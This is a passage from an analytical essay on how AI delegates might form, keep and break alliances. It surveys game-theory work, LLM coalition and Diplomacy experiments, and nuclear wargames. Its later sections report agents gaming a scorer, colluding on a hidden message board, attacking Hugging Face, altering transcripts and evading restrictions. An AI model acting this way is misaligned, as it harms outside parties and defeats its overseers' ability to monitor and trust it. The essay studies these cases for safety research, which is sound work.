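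Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these arrangements "very brittle". An extra space in Ben's program would start a fight, even if the program behaved identically. One sturdier version, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program that holds back outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until, after about 20 on average, one holds back without simulating and the rest copy it. Against an opponent that always attacks, this program holds back only 5% of the time, so the attacker averages 1.2, less than it would have got by holding back.

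Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read programs of this kind. They gave the models 239 programs for a repeated version of the same dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. If its errors were independent, a delegate with 88% accuracy would judge ten allies all correctly 28% of the time.

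They also had a model write programs for pairs of agents that could see each other's previous code. Code designed mainly to mislead its reader was common only among agents instructed to deceive, and those agents didn't score much better than their opponents. Newer models are probably better both at reading code and at writing code that misleads. The games had only two players, so they don't show how well agents would read the pledges of a whole coalition.

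*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English. One player can split 60 units with another or keep them all, and a language model makes the choice by reading both players' strategies and applying the first player's. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those that would share in return, and the worst was to keep everything.

A strategy called Chivalry is relevant to alliances because it defends third parties. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. A player gains a little by taking from a generous player but loses about five times as much when a protector stops sharing with it, so exploitation is worthwhile only if there are more than five victims for every protector. But another strategy punished players for being generous to exploiters. When Glass simulated competition from 2,000 random starting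 mixtures, the generous players survived in only about a fifth of them. The result may depend on which nine strategies were in the game.

### Whether the pledge shown is the pledge that runs

In Glass's game the published text decides the action, so nobody can show one strategy and follow another, but a real delegate might. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that others may be unable to inspect an agent's code fully, and that the agent's owner may change it after they have looked. If the code consists mostly of calls to a language model, reading it may reveal little about what the agent will do. Glass recalls a tournament in which programs could read one another's code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Publishing a decision procedure could also show attackers its weaknesses.

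*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce a contract on an agent without inspecting the agent. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. The Airlock blocks each action unless the agent supplies a valid mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists and the booking fails.

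Both parties can use remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software loaded on it, to check which version of the Airlock is running. They no longer have to trust the agent or each other, but they must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world.

An alliance could use an Airlock to hold assets. Chloe's delegate might place computing power there, to be released once Ben's delegate proves that it is under attack. The pledge would survive even if Chloe deleted her delegate and started another. A promise not to attack is harder to secure, because the Airlock constrains only the agent inside it and Ana could run a copy elsewhere. Locked hardware has the same gap, since its rules don't apply to other chips. Ana could put down a deposit that she would lose if any of her agents attacked, but then somebody would have to prove that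 the attacker was hers. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without a persistent identity can return under a new one.

Many agents' pledges are not yet binding. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that agents cannot keep, such as saying that a colleague will call back when the agent has no colleague who could. A delegate has the same problem if it promises help from other agents running on its model, since one agent can't directly commit another.

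*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models keep a promise even after the party they made it to has released them, while larger ones drop a promise if anyone directly tells them they may. An aggressor might therefore stop an alliance from responding just by telling its members that they needn't help. A rule stating who may release an agent from a promise, together with the agent's own record of its promises, reduced the problem.

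### What each kind of pledge does

Even if these difficulties are solved and Chloe's delegate can bind itself, it still has to decide what to promise. Each type of alliance clause prevents some failures and makes others worse.

A delegate that promises to fight beside Ben's delegate whatever happens removes Ben's fear of abandonment and stops Chloe's from passing the buck, but it must also join any war that Ben's starts. In the earlier example with 20 random pacts per delegate, a war stayed small as long as each pact drew its holder in less than 5% of the time. If every pact were unconditional, that figure would be 100%, and one reckless strike would bring in 20 delegates, then 400, then 8,000, and nearly all eight billion within about ten steps.

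A promise to help only if Ana's delegate strikes first avoids this. It raised the suspicion at which Ben's would strike first from 37.5% to 75% in the earlier example, but Ben's had reason to doubt that Chloe's would stick to the condition when attack was easy. Binding removes that doubt, provided that something can establish who struck first. If the judge is sometimes wrong, Ben's delegate may get help for a war it started or be denied help when it is the victim. These are the thresholds for the same example:

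| Chance that the judge is wrong | Suspicion at which Ben's strikes first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |

If the judge is no more accurate than a coin flip, Ben's delegate is as ready to strike as if it had no ally. Even a 10% error rate may be hard to achieve, because either side can forge records or provoke the other into a response that looks like a first strike. The parties would also have to agree on whether probing another's defences counts as an attack.

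Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert in advance, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, to rule on clauses that call for judgement. The expert's first verdict on a given question stands, so nobody can keep asking until they get a different answer. But an attacker with a copy of the model could test forgeries on it until one passed.

A third clause limits how much help is given. Suppose Ana's delegate has a strength of 5 and Ben's has 4, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Ana's delegate would gain 100 units if it won, and would lose 48 by fighting.

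| Most that Chloe's will contribute | Ana's chance of winning | Ana's expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 45% | −2.5 |
| 3 | 42% | −6.3 |

A cap of 1 limits what Chloe's delegate can lose but doesn't prevent the attack. A cap of 2 prevents it and keeps a third of Chloe's strength out of danger. But if Ana's delegate can read the pledge, it knows exactly how much more strength it needs. Many small caps might work better than one large one, since 20 allies contributing 0.1 each would deter Ana's delegate just as well as Chloe's delegate contributing 2. A reckless partner would then endanger only a small part of each ally's resources.

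### Deterrence versus restraint

A strong promise to an ally deters its enemies, but it may make the ally less willing to compromise. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing called this the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, modelled it as a game among a challenger, a protégé and a defender. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's delegates can play these roles.

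1. Ana's delegate either makes a demand on Ben's or leaves things as they are.
2. If it makes one, Ben's concedes or holds firm.
3. If Ben's holds firm, Chloe's supports it or doesn't.
4. With support, Ana's must back down or fight. Without it, Ben's has to give in, and it may also leave Chloe's for another ally.

In their numerical example, war is worth 1 to the defender, abandoning an ally that stays loyal is worth 2, and abandoning one that then leaves is worth 0. If Chloe's delegate knows that Ana's will fight, it can expect 1 from supporting Ben's and 2(1 − *q*) from abandoning it, where *q* is the chance that Ben's would then leave. Support is therefore the better choice only if *q* is above one half. Below that, a firm promise of support isn't believable, and the best policy is a "straddle", or supporting the ally only some of the time. This may deter a hesitant challenger, but never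 one that would rather fight than back down.

A delegate that could bind itself would have a better option. In the same example, the challenger values the status quo at 4, war at 1 at most, and the breakup of its opponents' alliance at 8. If Chloe's delegate bound itself to a lottery with a 60% chance of support, a demand would be worth at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8 to Ana's delegate, so even a challenger willing to fight would keep the status quo. This calculation goes beyond the paper, in which the defender can't commit and does what suits it best when the time comes. The commitment would work only if nobody could predict or rig the lottery.

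But Ben's delegate in this game can only respond to demands, so the model describes a stubborn ally better than a reckless one. If the delegate could also start a war, the same lottery would give it a 60% chance of help.

Some historical evidence suggests that allies can restrain one another. According to Zagare and Kilgour, Germany made a defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary in 1879 partly to deter Russia and partly to encourage Austria-Hungary to settle its dispute with Russia over the Balkans, and by 1881 all three were partners. In 1913, Austria-Hungary gave way in a Balkan crisis when Germany withheld its support. The historian Donald Kagan argues that the Moroccan crisis of 1911 ended peacefully because Britain restrained France and was firm with Germany.

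These are a few chosen cases, and other causes may explain how they ended. In the Bosnian crisis of 1908–1909, German leaders supported Austria-Hungary because they feared losing it to the other side. In 1914, Britain again kept both France and Germany guessing about what it would do, and war came anyway. Russia's foreign minister later wrote that a clear British warning might have prevented it. Zagare and Kilgour doubt that Britain could have given a warning that Germany would believe, because the cabinet was divided and, until Germany invaded Belgium, the public wanted to stay neutral. They think the policy failed because Germany preferred war to backing down.

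In most of these cases, restraint depended on the ally's freedom to refuse help. An unconditional pledge written in code would remove that freedom, but a pledge could preserve some of it by requiring the partner to accept arbitration before any help is due.

Scholars also disagree about what happens when an ally can easily find another partner, as delegates could. Timothy Crawford argues that third parties' efforts to prevent wars tend to fail when the adversaries have good alternative allies. Zagare and Kilgour found the opposite in their model, because a defender that fears losing its ally will support it and the challenger knows this. But their result assumes that the defender would rather fight than lose the ally. If Chloe's delegate could replace Ben's in a second, it would probably abandon Ben's rather than fight.

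### Racing to commit first

An agent's ability to bind itself can also cause conflict. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's bad behaviour created the options they face. Such agents give in to a threat if resisting would be worse, which rewards whoever makes the threat first. He warns that agents may therefore rush to commit, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster.

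In the earlier dispute over 100 hours of computing time, each delegate expected 40 hours from a fight, while an even split would give each of them 50. If Ana's delegate first binds itself to fight unless it gets 59 hours, Ben's delegate does best by accepting 41. But if both bind themselves to demand 59 at the same time, they fight and get an expected 40 each.

Binding at once is tempting even when it is dangerous. If the other side has already bound itself, binding yields one hour less than giving in (40 instead of 41). If it hasn't, binding yields nine hours more than an even split. Binding is therefore better on average unless the chance that the other side has already bound itself is above 90%. Both delegates can work this out, so both may bind themselves and end up fighting. Readable code makes this worse because it helps the other side see and believe a threat, and a threat works only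 if it does both.

Delegates could also race to stay out of a war. The first to bind itself not to help against an aggressor leaves the burden to the others, as Britain's war secretary wanted to leave it to France in the 1930s, but if they all bind themselves this way, nobody resists the aggressor.

One reply is that very capable AIs would see the trap and avoid it. Sceptics answer that skill at other kinds of problems may not carry over to this one, and that people might build bad commitments into early systems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the trap. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

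Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, after which each party confirms or withdraws its commitment based on what the others have done. Ana's and Ben's delegates would see that their demands add up to 118 hours and could both withdraw. But each would prefer that the other withdraw, so the race might resume when the waiting period ends.

Delegates could also adopt a rule of refusing any split worse than an even one, no matter how early the other side made its threat. A threat to fight for 59 hours would then gain nothing. But this works only if the delegates agree on what counts as even, which is harder when one is stronger or they are dividing several things.

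### Leaving the decision on war to the principal

A delegate could instead bind itself never to join a war without its principal's consent. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent get explicit approval before committing to anything irreversible or of high value, and entering a war is usually both. Chloe could then refuse to follow a reckless partner, and she might not be fooled by a false report that fooled every delegate running the same model as hers.

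Requiring principals' consent slows the response. The earlier pledge needed eight of ten allies, and with each available 95% of the time, it had enough 99% of the time. If the attack will succeed within minutes and each principal has only a 60% chance of seeing the request and agreeing in time, eight or more consent only 17% of the time. Asking 20 allies raises the chance of getting eight to 98%, but an aggressor could attack while most principals were asleep, or send false alarms for weeks until they stopped answering.

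The veto also makes the pledge less binding, since anyone who reads the code sees only an instruction to ask Chloe. Her partner faces some risk of abandonment, and her uncertain answer works like a straddle. Deterrence can still work. In Zagare and Kilgour's example, a 60% chance of support was enough to deter the challenger, as long as the challenger couldn't tell in advance whether support would come.

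Principals could shorten the delay by deciding some things in advance. Chloe might make defensive help automatic and let her delegate send up to a fixed amount of any other help before asking her. An attacker would then meet some resistance in the first minutes, and no ally could commit all of Chloe's resources without her knowledge.

### Whether binding agreements replace an enforcer

If delegates can make binding promises, they may not need an authority above them. Tennenholtz's programs stay at peace by reading each other's code, and the Airlock carries out a contract without needing anyone's approval afterward. Ciliberto and colleagues write that "the parties check what runs, not who runs it", so any host can run the program.

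Experiments with language models suggest that binding agreements help agents cooperate a great deal more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, and scored the results from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game with no agreement | 7% |
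| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that move payments between players | 80% |

The two best arrangements both relied on the experimenters' software to carry out what the players had agreed, so the contracts needed an enforcer even without a government. Repeated play needed no enforcer and came third. Its score rose to 99% when the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models. This is some evidence that delegates can cooperate without enforcement, at least when they keep meeting the same partners.

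Outside an experiment, someone has to provide that software and a way to check it. Remote attestation depends on the chip maker's signing keys, and anyone who could forge a signature could deceive everyone who relied on it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic commitment systems have their own security risks. If thousands of alliances used the same model to judge who struck first, whoever controlled that model could decide who got help in a war.

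Whether an agreement needs an enforcer seems to depend on what it has to do. For trades and help with a fixed limit, an escrow can hold everything at stake, and it has no power over anything else. Preventing conquest is different, because an aggressor strong enough to win has no reason to sign. Others would have to pledge enough force to defeat it, and a mechanism that could direct that force would be an enforcer, even if it were only open-source code.

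Such an enforcer need not be a single body. Thompson argues that even an AI too strong to punish will limit what it takes if people can leave for a rival, since driving them away reduces its future income. Competing hosts might restrain one another in the same way if people could move their contracts between them. But Chloe's pledged assets guarantee her promise to Ben only if she can't withdraw them whenever she distrusts the host, so she can't protect herself by leaving until the pledge expires.

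## What today's AI agents do when they can form alliances

Contracts made language models cooperate in the *CoopEval* experiments, but software had to carry out those contracts. In other experiments, agents can pick partners, help them and desert them, and nothing enforces their promises. This setting is closer to that of delegates under anarchy, although the groups are small and the agents' winnings exist only inside the experiment.

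### Two agents against a third

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents shared one GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent started with $180, enough to run the first job at the low price, and earned $500 for finishing it. The second job cost $120 at the low price but $600 at the high one, which no agent could afford. So an agent could succeed only by finishing both jobs in the first 20 hours, which left room for at most two agents.

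The agents queued in the order A, B, C, and each went to the back after finishing a job. An agent that had just finished could use a "guarantee" to move one of the others to the front. Nobody told the agents to form alliances.

In four of six trials, A guaranteed C after its first job. It never guaranteed B, which was next in line anyway. In some logs, A gave its reason as "Creating an ally". In others, it reasoned that the move would not affect its own profit but would unsettle its competitors. C guaranteed A in four of the six trials and B in the other two. C probably guaranteed A in the same four trials in which A had guaranteed C, though the paper's wording leaves this open.

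The table shows what the queue allowed. The first row follows from the rules, and Huang and colleagues observed the other two.

| Order of jobs in the cheap 20 hours | Hours used | Agents that finish both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (nobody uses a guarantee) | 18 | None, since two hours are too few for a second job |
| A, C, A, C (guarantees are free) | 20 | A and C |
| A, C, A (each guarantee costs $80) | 16 | A |

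Without guarantees, everyone fails, so the rules almost forced the agents to find a partner. The experiment shows that agents can spot such an alliance unprompted, but not that they would look for one when they could manage alone.

The last row shows how the alliance broke. After A's second job, C still needed one more guarantee, and A had nothing left to gain from giving it. A gave the guarantee when it was free and withheld it when it cost $80. C had already paid $80 to move A forward, so C would have been richer if it had refused. In the coalition models, Ben's delegate foresees this kind of desertion and stays out, but C didn't.

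Six trials are too few to show how common any of this is, since four out of six is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 90%.

Huang and colleagues also had three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds. The goods cost 10 to supply, the lowest price won each sale, and the sellers could send one another non-binding messages. Competition should have pushed prices down towards 10. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with plain instructions, and in three of five when the instructions gave the agents a patient personality that valued long-term rewards. This happened in none of five runs when the instructions advised the agents to value long-term returns but gave them no personality. Warnings against such behaviour often failed without enforcement.

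### Whether the agents' coalitions last

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 formed groups to do tasks together. The agents had different strengths in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Guo and colleagues counted an outcome as stable if no single agent would have preferred to move to another group.

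With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of outcomes were stable, compared with 58.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 73.2% when it led the agents through five steps for comparing coalitions. Guo and colleagues think consistency matters more than good judgement here, since an agent that always prefers the same bad group still helps keep the arrangement stable, while one that answers differently each time unsettles it.

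Small inconsistencies add up. As an illustration, if an agent gives its usual answer to a close decision 95% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it will give its usual answer on all of six such decisions about 74% of the time, and on all of a hundred less than 1% of the time. A large population could also be stable in most places while a few groups kept changing.

The experiment's test considers only agents that leave one at a time, while the test for a self-enforcing coalition also considers agents that leave together. The groups also had no enemy, so the experiment can't show whether allies stay together under attack.

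The paper's method of valuing coalitions has a further problem. It scores a group by its members' best skills, minus a penalty for coordination. In the paper's worked example, two agents get 0.10 each as a pair, and all three get 0.02 each as a single group, but the same formula gives each agent at least 0.30 for working alone. If the experiments resembled this example, the stable outcome may often have been no alliance.

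### Coalitions that follow existing lines

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, gave agents the roles of real institutions and had them respond to real AI policies, such as the 2022 American limits on chip exports to China. They based each role on public records of the institution's actions. An agent could send a named partner a proposal stating what it offered and what it needed in return.

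In one test, agents made 74 proposals without seeing one another's. Fourteen matched, forming seven coalitions. For example, the agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner in a public programme that gives researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute to that programme, but they and four other firms made separate commitments, so the simulation was right about the partners but wrong about the form of the arrangement.

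In another test, 13 actors formed 77 coalitions, and none crossed the line between the United States and China. Chance can't easily explain this, because if a tenth of the possible partnerships had crossed the line, agents choosing at random would have avoided it all 77 times in only about one of 3,000 tries. When Le and colleagues instructed the agents to reach across the line, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

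Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to the instruction and describe the boundary as a strong default that the agents can drop. The default may come from the records in the agents' roles, or from what the underlying models have read about the two countries. Either way, agents with no quarrel of their own reproduced an existing one. Delegates might do the same with the rivalries of their principals' countries, which would push them towards the two camps of balance theory. A single instruction could prevent that, but whoever can give it to millions of delegates could also instruct them to stay on their own side.

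The agents lost nothing by choosing badly, and nobody tested whether they would keep a deal. Public records also cover lobbying and lawsuits better than they do private negotiation, where much alliance-making happens.

### Language models playing Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate, write their orders, and then reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding, so a player can agree to support a neighbour and attack it instead. Although one player's gain is another's loss, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that players still have to form coalitions to carry out their plans or stop somebody else's.

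In 2022 Meta introduced two agents for the game Diplomacy: Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game where Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home territories early on, which human players often regard as an act of war. An agent that doesn't share its neighbours' idea of what counts as an attack could start a war by accident. The mismatch would also make it harder for a judge to decide who struck first, and the defensive pledges described earlier depend on that decision.

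General-purpose language models have since played the game too, and the older ones did not negotiate well. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 held much less territory at the end of the game when it could talk to the other players than when it couldn't. DeepSeek-R1's results hardly changed when it could negotiate, apparently because it tended to make one-sided proposals and provoke conflict anyway. *SPIN-Bench* also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 messages from these games, and found that the volume of messages overwhelmed o1 and that models often kept to simple patterns of communication after a betrayal or when a new alliance appeared. An agent that doesn't respond to these events can't deter betrayal or balance against a new alliance.

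*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play Diplomacy. After each round of talks, the software prompts the model to list the moves it has agreed to, state whether it intends to carry them out, and rate every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. These answers help distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind or a misread board, which can't be done from the moves alone. In one case study, Kimi-K2, playing France, uses its stronger position to pressure Italy, played by Devstral-Small. Delegates running on models of unequal quality might face each other in the same way.

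The game Diplomacy probably makes betrayal look more common than it would be among delegates. A player who wants to win outright eventually has to turn on its allies, whereas two delegates that trade every day can both keep gaining.

### Simulated crises and nuclear weapons

The usual starting point for wargames between language models is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). Eight agents each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models tested escalated in some form and tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' stated reasons appealed to deterrence or to the advantage of striking first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that none of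 the models de-escalated during a simulation.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They also remembered what the other side had done.

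Press accounts of the results differ. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reports that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, which would be 20 of the 21. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. They also differ on how often the other side backed down after nuclear threats or use (18% in one, 25% in the other). Both report that no model ever gave in. In 86% of games, according to Jacobs, a model went further than its own reasoning had called for.

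An agent that never backs down makes credible threats, but it is a dangerous ally for anyone who wants to stay out of its wars. Such an agent may be hard to identify in advance. Live Science reports that GPT-5.2 was passive at first and that opponents learned to exploit this, but that it became ruthless when it faced a deadline. Anyone who had tested it only in games without deadlines would have misjudged it.

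The paper compares these results with an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who recorded nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where each player gains by exploiting the other. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even against hostile ones, with disastrous results for themselves, and Claude adapted to its opponents. Payne found striking parallels to this behavior in the nuclear games, although those used a later generation of models. If delegates inherited such habits, an aggressor who knew which model a delegate ran on could guess whether it was safe to attack.

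Some of Payne's games include allies. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he describes one scenario as "the slow burn of a fragmenting alliance" that a hostile third party exploits. Models played only the two rival powers, so the game tests how far a leader will go to hold its alliance together, but not whether an ally would follow a reckless leader or restrain it.

According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Hua and colleagues have already simulated both world wars with language models, in a system called WarAgent. But an invented crisis with the same structure as 1914 would be a fairer test of whether agents follow their allies into war, because the models' training data includes a great deal about that war. An agent playing Germany might follow Austria-Hungary because it recalls that Germany did.

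League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. The models may have learned to do so from stories in which crises end badly, or the games may encourage it by offering many ways to escalate. If the games are the cause, we can learn little from the results about delegates that spend most of their time trading.

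A comparison with people helps a little. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but the models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Later work still doesn't show how models behave when they can form alliances. For example, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test of how models answer nuclear-policy questions, but their answers can't show how several agents would respond to one another.

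### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was not designed as an experiment on alliances, so it lacks the controls of the studies above, but it involved more capable agents, in far larger numbers, and a real victim.

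OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

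The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure the most they could do. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

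Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents, and began leaving messages for them. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had got their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

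The belief behind this was wrong, since the scorer didn't check how the agents had reached their answers. So hundreds of agents attacked an outside company partly because they shared a mistake, much as the powers of 1914 shared the mistaken belief that attacking would be easy.

The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. The agents developed signals for claiming, pausing or vetoing a piece of work, but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out. When an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in, hundreds of them leaving other work to do so. At least one refused, after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

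The attack faded on 12 July, after many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer. The coordinators may have played the same role as the hubs in the alliance networks described earlier.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. In June, a monitoring tool had flagged activity by agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. So the agents' principal could have restrained them and didn't, which is a poor sign for plans that rely on principals to hold back reckless delegates.

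### Chain-ganging, imitation or shared purpose

The agents joined the attack on Hugging Face so quickly that it looks like chain-ganging, but they faced no common danger. If the attack had failed, nobody would have turned on the agents that stayed out, and those agents' tests would have gone on as before.

Some agents were reluctant, though. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It tried to delay, then was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to honour their commitments. This resembles entrapment, but the pressure came from persuasion and a sense of obligation rather than a common enemy.

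Shared purpose explains more, since the agents on the board mostly had the same problem and a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. But it doesn't explain why so few left the work to others. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that each agent should have waited for another to take the risky steps, yet agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results.

Part of the reason is that an agent sacrificed little if its task was impossible or its time had nearly run out. But such an agent also had little to gain, since any discovery would come too late to help it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they expected the board's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Andrew Hall, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called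 the behaviour "rational sacrifice" for the greater good.

That inclination may have come from training. According to OpenAI, agents had left notes for one another on the same internal system in May, and the internal research model behind most of the July attack went through training while agents could leave such notes. If sharing information helped agents complete their training tasks, training may have reinforced the habit.

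Imitation is harder to separate from shared purpose. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it quickly, as followers of a crowd would. But nearly all of them ran on two models and many had similar problems, so each might have reached the same decision alone. The board's discussions centred on the unsolved tasks, which suggests that agents came and stayed because of a shared purpose. Imitation and recruitment probably had more influence on how many of them turned to Hugging Face on 11 July. Researchers could test this by recreating the situation in a sealed environment and telling some newcomers that five agents had joined and others that five hundred had.

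All of this depends on records that may be misleading. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied but weren't confident they would have noticed. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

A second case suggests that the incident wasn't a one-off. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they weren't supposed to be able to write to it. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.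 They could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so they know less about the motive. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI's staff found out, probably because the company stepped in. Both groups came from one developer, so they don't show that other companies' agents would behave the same way.

### What this says about delegates with separate principals

The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a developer, which was also their principal, and had nearly the same goal. Delegates would have billions of principals, many of whom compete with each other. The incident is therefore better evidence about what happens inside a bloc than about relations between blocs.

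Even then, the share of agents that acted together depends on which agents one counts. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, only 3.5% joined. If 58% of the delegates on each of the four AI models described earlier acted together, the effective number of powers would be about 10. At 3.5%, it would be about 2,700. The 58% figure may be the better guide for delegates, because they would have open channels to one another, while most of OpenAI's agents never found the board. Differences between their principals' goals would push the effective number above 10.

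More troubling, agents gave up their own tasks to help others. A delegate that did so would be working against the person it represents. Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power depends on Ana's and Ben's delegates checking each other, and a delegate that treats others on its model as peers might not do that. The agents sharing a GPU had separate goals and behaved differently. Two of them shut out the third, and one dropped its partner over $80. It isn't clear which behavior to expect when two delegates run on the same model but serve rival principals.

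More capable agents may not behave like the ones in these studies. They would probably look further ahead, so a more capable C might have refused to help A unless it got something first. This would make them more like the agents in the coalition models, for better and for worse. They might also hide their intentions better, which would make studies that rely on their stated reasons less informative. But the parallels Payne found between generations suggest that some habits last, so tests on today's models might be somewhat informative about later ones.

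None of these studies tests an agent in the position of Chloe's delegate, allied with a partner that has started a war for a bad reason. Such a test wouldn't be difficult to build. Ben's agent would attack Ana's without good cause, and Chloe's would choose whether to join. In half of the runs, Ben's defeat would leave Chloe's agent open to attack, and in the other half it wouldn't. Chain-ganging predicts that Chloe's agent joins mainly when Ben's defeat would expose it. If the true rates of joining were 70% and 30%, about 25 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

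The researchers could then run the test again with Ben's and Chloe's agents on different models. If Chloe's agent joined even when it was safe to stay out, but only when Ben's agent ran on the same model, the cause would be loyalty between copies, and making defence easier wouldn't stop her agent from joining.
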